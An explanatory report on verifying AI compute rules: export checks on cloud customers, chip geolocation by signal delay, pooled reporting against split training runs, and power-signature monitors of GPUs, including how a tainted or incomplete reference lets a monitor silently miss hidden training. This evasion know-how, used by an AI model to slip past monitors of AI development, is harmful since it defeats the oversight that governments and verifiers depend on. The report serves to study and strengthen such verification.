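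Ownership checks can catch subsidiaries of restricted companies that name checks miss. Before September 2025, BIS's Entity List of restricted companies covered only the companies it named, so a subsidiary with a different name could buy freely. BIS (2025) then extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. Under this rule, a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is restricted. If the stakes are 30% and 15%, it isn't, although BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag. BIS later suspended the rule, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that the agency has since extended the suspension.

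The licence requirements for advanced chips, by contrast, depend on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that they apply to a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A provider that checks only a customer's own address will therefore miss the Singapore branch of a Chinese firm, while one that rejects every customer with a Chinese shareholder will turn away companies that the rule permits.

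A front company can pass all of these checks without false documents. It has a real address, an owner in a permitted country and a name that appears on no list, and it pays its bills. The violation is that a restricted company uses the chips. The rule covers this case because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, but the provider may have no record of who the real user is. This also makes the miss rate very hard to measure, because a researcher would need a sample of customers whose real users are known, and the most successful front companies would be missing from it.

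### What a wrong answer costs

Suppliers have good reason to be cautious. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a chip-equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping about $126 million of machinery to a listed Chinese company without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the penalty, twice the value of the goods, as the maximum the statute allows. Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed in June to pay about $36 million, half the value of the $72 million in sales.

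Suppose that a supplier makes a profit of $10 (an invented figure) on every $100 of chips, and that the government catches every violation. At the maximum penalty of $200, the sale is worth making only if the chance that the customer is restricted is below 5%. The supplier would therefore refuse a group of customers even if 19 in 20 were compliant. If the penalty were half the value of the goods, as in Bosch's case, the break-even point would rise to 20%. Refusing a compliant customer costs the supplier only the $10 profit, and the customer bears the rest of the harm.

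Data centre operators who continue without a licence after the 90 days face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA. These restrictions could cost an operator that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

Providers also face legal risk from past rentals. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, as National Law Review explains. In BIS's view, a provider could therefore have broken the law even if it identified every customer correctly. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, so courts may narrow it.

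### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Export officials also want to know whether a chip is still in the country its owner shipped it to. One proposed check uses the speed of light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

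Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after T milliseconds, and the chip needed at least t milliseconds to sign it, the distance d between the landmark and the chip obeys

d ≤ 200 × (T − t) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If t is set to zero, the cautious choice, a round trip of 20 milliseconds puts the chip within 2,000 km. This holds however bad the network is, since congestion and detours can slow a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light in fibre. A distant chip therefore cannot appear close, provided that its key has never left the hardware.

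A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip. Suppose a rule requires a chip to show that it is within 1,000 km of the landmark, which means its reply must arrive within 10 milliseconds. For a compliant chip 300 km away, a straight cable would give a round trip of 3 milliseconds. Real cables take detours, and if this one is 50% longer, the trip takes 4.5 milliseconds. Network equipment might add 1 millisecond, for a total of 5.5, and the chip passes. If congestion then adds 6 milliseconds, the total is 11.5, which only shows that the chip is within 1,150 km, so it fails the check even though it hasn't moved.

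The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough. If a chip at its declared location failed 20% of attempts independently, it would fail ten in a row about once in ten million checks. But the attempts aren't independent, because a broken cable can force traffic onto a longer route for days. All ten attempts then fail together, probably for every chip at the site.

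A looser limit reduces these false alarms but makes the check less useful. A circle of 2,000 km radius covers about 12.5 million square kilometres, more than the area of any country except Russia. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius, so the verifier needs landmarks close to the data centres, preferably several of them. Changing the limit doesn't help when a chip doesn't reply. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be in a warehouse, under repair or on a network its owner keeps off the internet for security.

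In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg and colleagues used delay measurements to check the locations of 2,269 ordinary servers that seven commercial services advertised as being in particular countries. A third were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. A verifier using this method on chips would have to decide what to do when the measurements could neither confirm nor rule out a chip's claimed location.

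Nvidia has built location software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose whether to install it and that it would come first to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the report, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services do. It suits owners who want to keep track of their chips, but smugglers would not install it because it is voluntary.

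The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. It had not passed by March 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill that March, objecting to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). The objection that the mechanisms are untested has some merit with regard to false alarms, and more if a failed check also stops the chip.

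Governments can check location from records too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An official could compare the two. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each. If a data centre imported that many and never drew more than 1 megawatt, its operator would need to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as an unfinished building.

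Even a perfect location check would not have detected the rentals that led to the November rule, because those chips were where their owners said they were.

### Training split across accounts or providers

A customer can split a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit, and run them under different accounts or with different cloud providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large cash deposit to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Each provider sees a medium-sized job from a paying customer. A workload classifier on each machine might correctly identify every part as training, but the violation is in the total compute, which no single provider can calculate.

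Their remedy is for providers to verify their customers' identities, record how much computing each job used and how much data it exchanged, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. They argue that providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance.

In the first of the procedure's two stages, a job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it exceeds three limits at once: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A job that exceeds only one or two of these limits is classed as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, so that the parts of a divided run still count.

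In the second stage, the software combines a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined operations exceed the legal compute threshold, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within three to four years, the customer goes on a list for inspection. The time limit is based on the view that a developer who needs longer will have fallen too far behind to matter.

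Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions and measure no error rates, but their limits suggest what false alarms to expect. Reaching 10^26 operations in three to four years takes roughly 800 to 1,050 H100s at full theoretical speed. Any customer with more than that would go on the list, including one that only runs inference. The New Carlisle site alone would have room for hundreds of such customers. The procedure could also count a hundred unrelated jobs of 10^24 operations as one run of 10^26, because it doesn't test whether one job continued the work of another.

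They accept extra false alarms because they expect few inspections, since few companies can afford the $100 million or so that they give as the cost of training a leading model. It is much less clear that few companies can rent a thousand chips.

Seferis and Fist see one way the method could miss training, which is if the training is split into parts that hardly communicate. In the experiments they cite, researchers cut communication about 500-fold, but only with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight GPUs each. They argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave a large and regular flow of data at the scale of a leading model.

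There is a second way, though, which they assume does not occur. The software adds up jobs by customer, so it has to link accounts that belong to the same customer. If a front company has passed the identity check, its share of a run that proceeds in stages is recorded under another identifier, and the software never counts the full total. Pooling therefore can't be more reliable than the customer checks it relies on. It also needs nearly all providers to take part. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host such runs, while Epoch AI's figures put around 29% of the world's AI compute outside the five largest owners.

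### The comparison with suspicious-transaction reports

Banks have run a system like this for decades. They verify their customers' identities, look for unusual patterns, and report suspicions to a central office, which can combine reports from many banks. In the United States, that office is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to its review of fiscal year 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and about 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

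Most suspicious activity reports lead to no known follow-up. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that EU authorities investigated only about 10% of such reports further. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or 4% of the alerts. Law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports from the typical bank that kept count. At those rates, roughly one alert in 600 would have led to follow-up by law enforcement.

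The institute wants lighter rules for its members, and follow-ups are a narrow measure of usefulness because investigators also search old reports when they open new cases. But Europol's figure for Europe is also low. Banks have an incentive to report too much because regulators can punish them for failing to file a report but seldom punish them for filing an unnecessary one. The penalties under the remote-access rule could give chip suppliers the same incentive.

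A pooled system for AI compute would handle far fewer cases than FinCEN does. Even with thousands of customers over the lower limits, inspectors could look at each one, which FinCEN could never do with 4.6 million reports.

However, a cloud provider can only estimate the number of operations, whereas a bank knows exactly how much money moved. A legal limit on compute also becomes outdated faster than a monetary one. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. Unless the compute threshold is lowered, it will let through increasingly capable models.

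Banks and police can also learn from convictions which kinds of report were worth filing. Nobody has such a record of confirmed cases of split training, so a central body would have little to learn from at first. It would also have less time to act than investigators of money laundering, who can use a report to help convict somebody years later. A typical large training run lasts about 100 days, and once it has finished, its owner can copy the model.

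## Monitors that fail without raising an alarm

A verifier that has never confirmed a violation can't easily tell whether its monitors work. If a year passes without an alarm, the operators may have kept to the agreement, or the monitors may have stopped working.

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, hours before a blackout in the United States and Canada, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, froze. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, nobody in the control room realised for over an hour that the computers were malfunctioning. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and discounted warnings from neighbouring companies.

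Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and its start-up checks confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm software, which was still frozen. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the report by the North American grid's reliability council (NERC), concludes that a full test at that point would have revealed the fault. It adds that the operators overlooked the lack of routine alarms. They would normally have expected scores of them in the 90 minutes or more before they began to suspect a problem.

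A monitor can be out of action for more than a year. In 2017, attackers spent 76 days in the network of the credit-reporting company Equifax and took personal data. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), Equifax didn't notice the data leaving because the device that inspected the traffic had been inactive for 19 months due to an expired security certificate.

These monitors had stopped working altogether. A monitor of AI compute can also run as designed, score every window and still miss every violation, as Kimpson showed in his November 2026 experiment on declared work.

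### Comparing a chip with its declared work

The idea behind the experiment came from Scher and Thiergart. They expected that identifying workloads from power use would be difficult when a state was trying to deceive the verifier, but thought temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible. The verifier could then record known workloads on the chips it would later monitor. Kimpson calls his version a signature check. It looks for departures from declared work, so the verifier doesn't need examples of training or have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

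Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200, in 62 runs over several days. He used three separate groups of recordings:

- about 57 minutes of declared work to fit the scoring model: half text generation, a quarter prompt processing and a quarter idle time
- about 28 minutes of declared work to set the threshold, half text generation and half idle time
- about 13 hours from a separate test day, which played no part in fitting the model or setting the threshold.

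The first two groups together form the reference, the verifier's record of what compliant use looks like.

The scoring model is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the reference windows at random values of randomly chosen features. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the others, and the fewer splits a window needs, the higher its score. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. The three-in-five rule starts an alarm, which ends after five consecutive windows stay below the threshold.

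On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. Kimpson counted those 47 as caught because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes.

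The single false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of those hours. The test included only 28 minutes of text generation and no prompt processing. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but that is little evidence about how often it would raise them on a chip that serves users all day.

An alarm from this monitor means that a job is undeclared, but the job may not be training. When Kimpson ran ordinary computing jobs that he had not declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have forgotten to declare a job.

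### Two incomplete references

Kimpson then left some of the declared work out of the reference, as an inspector might do by mistake. He distinguishes loud failures, which flood the verifier with false alarms and so show that something is wrong, from silent failures, which miss violations without any sign of trouble.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
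|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt processing, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 caught | One, while idle | None |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on when 164 of 188 began | On for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 missed | None | Silent |

The loud monitor is the version without idle data mentioned earlier. It was useless, but no verifier would have trusted it for long.

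The silent monitor differed from the working one only in that the recording used to set its threshold included idle time. It missed every hidden episode, even though this recording covered more of the declared work. It also raised no false alarms, while the working monitor raised one, so a verifier who judged the two by their false alarms would have chosen the silent one.

### How a percentile can hide a violation

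The fault comes from the rule that sets the threshold. If a threshold recording has 340 windows, half text generation and half idle, as in Kimpson's experiment, his 95% rule leaves 5% of them, or 17, above the threshold. The scores in this example are invented.

Suppose first that the verifier fitted the model on both kinds of work. All 340 windows resemble the data it was fitted on and score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the threshold ends up just below 0.6. Hidden training scores 0.7, so the monitor flags it.

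Now suppose the verifier fitted the model on text generation alone. The fitting data then contains no idle time, so all 170 idle windows score between 0.75 and 0.80. Only 17 windows may exceed the threshold, so the verifier has to raise it to near the top of the idle scores. Hidden training still scores 0.7, which is now below the threshold, and the monitor raises no alarm.

If the verifier leaves idle time out of the threshold recording as well, the threshold drops back to just below 0.6. The monitor catches the hidden training again, but it also raises a false alarm whenever the chip is idle.

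The measured thresholds followed the same pattern. With a model fitted only on text generation, adding idle time to the threshold recording raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The verifier had also left prompt processing out of the reference. The monitor flagged every window of prompt processing at the lower threshold, which would have alerted the verifier to the omission, but flagged none at the higher one.

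The percentile rule works only if nearly everything in the threshold recording resembles the model's training data. If work unlike the training data takes up more than 5% of the recording, it raises the threshold into the range of its own scores. A verifier could guard against this by checking each declared workload separately before combining them. That check would have exposed the idle windows in the example, because they all scored higher than any of the text generation.

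### Testing a monitor with known violations

A verifier can expose a silent failure with a positive control. This means feeding the monitor a known violation, or a safe imitation of one, to check that it still raises an alarm. Kimpson gave both monitors recordings of ordinary, undisguised training. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. A single control run would have distinguished them.

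FirstEnergy's technicians ran a weaker test when they restarted their server. They checked that the alarm process was running, but not that it could raise an alarm. The operators could still have noticed that the routine alarms had stopped. A verifier with a thousand monitors like Kimpson's might notice a similar change, since it would normally receive many false alarms a day, but a verifier monitoring one chip could not. If the monitors had been faulty from the start, the verifier would have no earlier false alarm rate to compare with.

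A monitor can pass an easy control and still miss harder cases. Kimpson tested a monitor whose threshold recording contained some training, which an operator might arrange deliberately. Once training made up just over 5% of the recording (18 of 358 windows), the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training, so a verifier who used ordinary training as the control would have rated it nearly perfect.

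This happens because the scores are close together. With the complete reference, nearly all training, hidden or not, scored between 0.66 and 0.71, and the threshold was 0.629. The hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658. A small rise in the threshold is therefore enough to hide that run while ordinary training still scores above it.

Training activity in the recordings used to fit the model caused a different pattern of misses. When ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor flagged none of a new ordinary training run. It still flagged 100% of LoRA training, a method that needs fewer resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. A control that used only LoRA would have passed, even though the monitor could no longer detect ordinary training, the most obvious violation.

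Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble declared work as closely as real hidden training would. This removes some of the signature check's advantage, because the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the model, even though the model itself can be built without them. The verifier also can't prepare a control for a disguise that nobody has thought of.

He also recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings, under conditions that prevent the operator from training. Nuclear warhead inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a weapon with a template, because they must first establish that the template was made from a genuine item. This may be harder on an AI chip, since the operator controls the software while the verifier is recording.

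### When the declared work drifts

Even an honest and complete reference can become outdated. Kimpson built a reference from ten windows, spread over about four minutes of a single text-generation run, and repeated this for runs on three different days. On average, a reference flagged 29% of the windows of the same work recorded on other days. It also flagged 11% of the remaining windows from its own run, so the change of day doesn't explain all of the 29%. For two runs recorded to the same protocol two days apart, a reference built from either run flagged 22% of the other's windows.

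This exploratory test was small and used a different rule to set the threshold, so its rates are not comparable with those of the main monitor. The full reference, recorded over several days, did much better, flagging only 5 of 850 windows of text generation from four days, each the first window of its run. Kimpson concludes that a verifier should record the reference over several sessions.

Idle time varied more. The monitor flagged 9% of the idle windows in the threshold recording, but only 0.1% of those from the test day, one day earlier. The unusual idle windows had pushed the threshold up, so text generation rarely exceeded it on the test day. The threshold depended heavily on 14 minutes of idle time. When Kimpson resampled the two runs used to set it, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

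Drift can therefore cause either false alarms or missed violations. The monitor raises more false alarms if declared work changes after the verifier has made the reference. If the verifier sets the threshold on an unusual day, the threshold is too high and the monitor may miss violations on normal days.

Large clusters have more sources of drift than a single card, including overheating chips and congested links that can slow a whole training run. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that such faults cut training speed by tens of percent, and that temperature changes shift it by 1 to 2% over a day. Declared inference would presumably vary for some of the same reasons. A verifier would have to renew the reference from time to time, and each time it could miss something or the operator could secretly add something.

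### One card and one small model

Kimpson ran all the AI workloads on a single card, using one small model, and the declaration contained only three entries. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models to a changing mix of customers, and every workload would have to be in the reference. Nobody has measured how much longer the recording would take, or how often inspectors would miss something.

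The evidence for prompt processing is especially weak. The monitor flagged only 1 of 170 windows, but Kimpson had used those windows to fit the model. He had no other recordings of prompt processing as declared work, so the monitor's false-positive rate on new recordings is unknown.

Some of the idle signal may also have come from the measuring equipment. The recorder had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to sample properly, and these were recorded as false slower ones. The false fluctuations hardly mattered during training, but when the chip was idle and drew little current, they could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. The idle windows have a large effect on the threshold, but Kimpson didn't test whether a filter would change the results.

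The tests of disguised training covered five strategies, none of which was adapted to this monitor. They also omitted the strategy that had most reduced detection in the earlier studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari. The 188 detections are good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence that it would work against a state with time to study it. An honest mistake in the reference was enough to cause the silent failure, so that failure can happen without such an opponent.

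### False bombs and a false signal from space

Airports test their baggage screeners with positive controls every day. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. Regulators in many countries require it. The tests are meant to measure how many threats screeners detect and to keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

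In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to insert a false threat into 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Overall, though, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The projected images were therefore useful for comparing screeners but overstated how well the checkpoint detected real items.

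One possible reason is that some of the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

These flaws may matter less than the screeners' ratings suggest. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 other screeners to search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but few images had this flaw. Without it, the estimated miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

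Easy tests also stop distinguishing good screeners from poor ones. Buser and colleagues found that, in the first six months, 93 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. By the last six months, detection rates had risen so close to the maximum that the same comparison took 189 images. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise images they had seen before, and the data can't show which. A verifier that reused the same few controls for years could face the same uncertainty about its human reviewers.

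Projected threats also test only part of a checkpoint, because no real object passes through the X-ray machine. Kimpson's control had the same limit. He fed recordings of training to the scoring model, which tested the model and the threshold but would not have revealed a probe that had since come loose. Running real training on the monitored chip would test the probe too, but the operator would have to cooperate and would know when the test was happening.

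Physicists searching for gravitational waves have tested their whole detection process, including the people in it. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the detectors' data. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes what followed. The scientists on duty noticed the signal soon after it appeared and alerted partner telescopes. Over the next six months, teams analysed it, wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They knew that any signal might be a test, but they didn't learn that this one was until they opened a sealed envelope in March 2011.

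The test itself had faults. The analysts had put the source in the wrong part of the sky and misidentified one of the two objects. Within hours they traced both mistakes to the software that created the false signal. That software was out of date and contained a sign error. When a monitor fails a positive control, the verifier therefore has to check the control as well as the monitor.

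## Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

A positive control can show that a monitor still detects violations, but not how many of its alarms are true. When violations are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor works as designed and has very low error rates.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a verifier monitors 10,000 clusters, that 10 of them are in violation, and that the monitor makes one decision about each. Take the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for their chip-counter detector, 98.9% detection and 3.06% false positives. The monitor then flags about 10 violators (9.89 on average). It also flags 3.06% of the 9,990 compliant clusters, which is about 306. Only 3% of its alarms are true. (The published rates are per 30-second window. Nobody has measured rates per cluster, so the example borrows these only for illustration.)

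The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction of alarms that are correct equals the share of all cases that are violations and raise an alarm, divided by the share of all cases that raise an alarm, including compliant ones.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given cluster is in violation are 10 to 9,990. An alarm multiplies those odds by d/f, here about 32, which gives 323 to 9,990, or a probability of about 3%. The alarm is strong evidence because it makes a violation about 30 times as likely, but a violation is still unlikely because the initial probability was one in a thousand.

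| Clusters in violation, out of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

With 10 violators, raising the detection rate to 100% would add only 0.1 true alarms on average. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the published figure.

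Nobody knows the base rate of violations in AI compute. It depends partly on the monitor, because operators who expect to be caught will break the rules less often, which lowers the monitor's precision. A verifier can raise the base rate by monitoring only sites already under suspicion, for example after a whistleblower's tip, but will then miss violations everywhere else.

The argument is best known from computer security, where Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software catches both and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls slightly, to 58%. But if it catches both and wrongly flags one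 event in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what such software can do more than the detection rate does.

His numbers were assumptions, but later experience supports them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted and that the field still had no clear idea how low the false-positive rate has to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams suppress false alarms, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were successful attacks.

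Rare violations make alarms less reliable but make the absence of an alarm more reliable. In the example of 10,000 clusters, about 9,684 raise no alarm, and on average only 0.11 of these are violators, so the absence of an alarm is wrong in about one case in 88,000. But violations are so rare that it would still be right for about 999 clusters in 1,000 if the monitor were switched off.

### Hundreds of decisions a day

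A real monitor checks each site repeatedly, so even a low false-positive rate per check can produce many false flags. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a facility-meter tracker had a false-positive rate of 1% per five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a compliant site would average 2.9 false flags a day, and 1,000 compliant sites would have 2,880. If the windows were independent, 94% of compliant sites would have at least one false flag on any given day, so a verifier who accused a site after a single flag would soon accuse them all.

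To keep the chance of a false flag to 1% per site per day, the verifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0035% per window. Shorter windows give earlier warnings but require more decisions. Axelsson expected the same trend in computer security, where faster computers would log more events but intrusions would not increase as quickly.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, waiting for several flags close together, or adding up evidence over a whole run, but each method has drawbacks.

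### Setting the threshold by cost

The first version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms as a curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve.

Which point is best depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, F the cost of acting against a compliant operator, and M the cost of ignoring a violation that action would have stopped. Acting has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the alarm has an average cost of p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

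p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that ignoring a violation does 1,000 units of harm, a needless inspection does 10 and a needless shutdown does 500 (all invented figures). An inspection is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is true exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. A shutdown is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 500/1,500, or about 33%. An alarm with a 3% chance of being true justifies sending an inspector but not stopping the machines. Whether a monitor is accurate enough therefore depends on what will happen after an alarm.

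The verifier should set the threshold at the score where a case has the break-even probability. Precision is an average over all alarms, and the lowest-scoring alarms are less likely to be true than the average. So a monitor could have a precision well above 1% and still produce many alarms that aren't worth an inspection.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives each window a probability of training, so users can move the threshold without refitting the detector. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to choose a low threshold, and a cloud provider to choose a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Neither should treat the output as the actual probability, because Rahman and Tajdari weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally, which assumes a base rate of one half. At that base rate, an output of 97% means odds of 32 to 1. At a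 base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same evidence gives a probability of about 3%, and a violation is as likely as not only when the output is about 99.9%.

How many violations a higher threshold misses depends on how well the scores separate violations from permitted work. In Kimpson's test of declared work on one card, the monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, with at most four false alarms, as he varied the share of threshold-setting windows allowed to exceed the threshold from 1% to 10%. The facility meter's tracker already missed 73% of windows under the hardest disguise at a false-positive rate of 1% per window, and a higher threshold could only add to those misses. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a more thorough scoring method, which combines all possible paths through the frequencies instead of using the best one. On a fresh set of simulated windows, it raised detection of that disguise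 only from 28% to 36%.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in computer security. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. A verifier of AI compute can also wait, since a large training run lasts months.

### Waiting for three flags in five

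Kimpson's rule of three flags in five is a wait of a few seconds. If each compliant window has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that a group of five has at least three flags is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five flags, and the 10 and 5 count the ways of arranging three and four flags. The rule cuts the rate more than 40-fold, from 5% to 0.12%. That is still too high for continuous use, because with 17,280 five-second windows a day, about 20 groups would meet the condition by chance on every chip.

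By the same arithmetic, if training exceeds the threshold in 99% of windows, nearly every group of five qualifies. If a well-disguised run exceeds it in only 27% of windows, just 13% of groups qualify, so the monitor takes longer to detect the run and may miss a short one. The rule also magnifies drift in the share of idle windows that exceed the threshold. Kimpson found that this share was 9% on one day. At that rate, 0.63% of groups would qualify, more than five times as many as at 5%.

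All of these figures assume independent windows, but Kimpson's windows overlap. Neighbouring windows share four fifths of their data, and a group of five covers only nine seconds. A disturbance that lasts one second lies inside four or five consecutive windows. If it is strong enough to push one over the threshold, it may push all of them over and start an alarm on its own. If neighbouring windows always gave the same result, waiting for three of them would leave the rate at 5%.

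Kimpson's results suggest that the dependence is substantial. On the test day, about 0.1% of idle windows exceeded the threshold. If they had done so independently, one group in 100 million would have contained three such windows, giving about 0.0003 expected alarms in 8.35 hours, but the monitor raised one. A single alarm isn't enough to tell whether the overlap caused it or the idle chip did something unusual for several seconds, but independent errors are an unlikely explanation.

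Overlapping the windows makes the monitor faster. Three separate windows take at least 15 seconds to record, whereas Kimpson's monitor had a median delay of 3.0 seconds. His shortest hidden episodes lasted 5.1 seconds and could have filled only one separate window. He also tried other rules, from two flags in three windows to five in five. Each caught all 188 episodes, with at most two false alarms during text generation and four while the chip was idle. The exact rule seems to matter little when nearly every window of training exceeds the threshold, as it did in this test.

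### Adding up evidence over a day

A fixed rule such as three in five counts a window just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and soon drops both from the count. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that keeps a running total based on the size of every score. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain this family of methods as a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against a claim, here that the site is compliant. Each bet is set so that, if the claim is true, the sceptic can't expect to make a profit. A sceptic who still multiplies the money a thousandfold has good reason to reject the claim.

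For each five-minute window, the software first compares the tracker's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated compliant windows. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of compliant windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

A low p-value means that few compliant windows look so much like training. The software then converts it into an e-value, the factor by which the bet multiplies the sceptic's money:

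e = 1 / (2√p)

| Compliant windows scoring at least as high, out of 5,000 | p-value | e-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5,001 | 35.4 |
| 49 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 1,250 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All | 1 | 0.5 |

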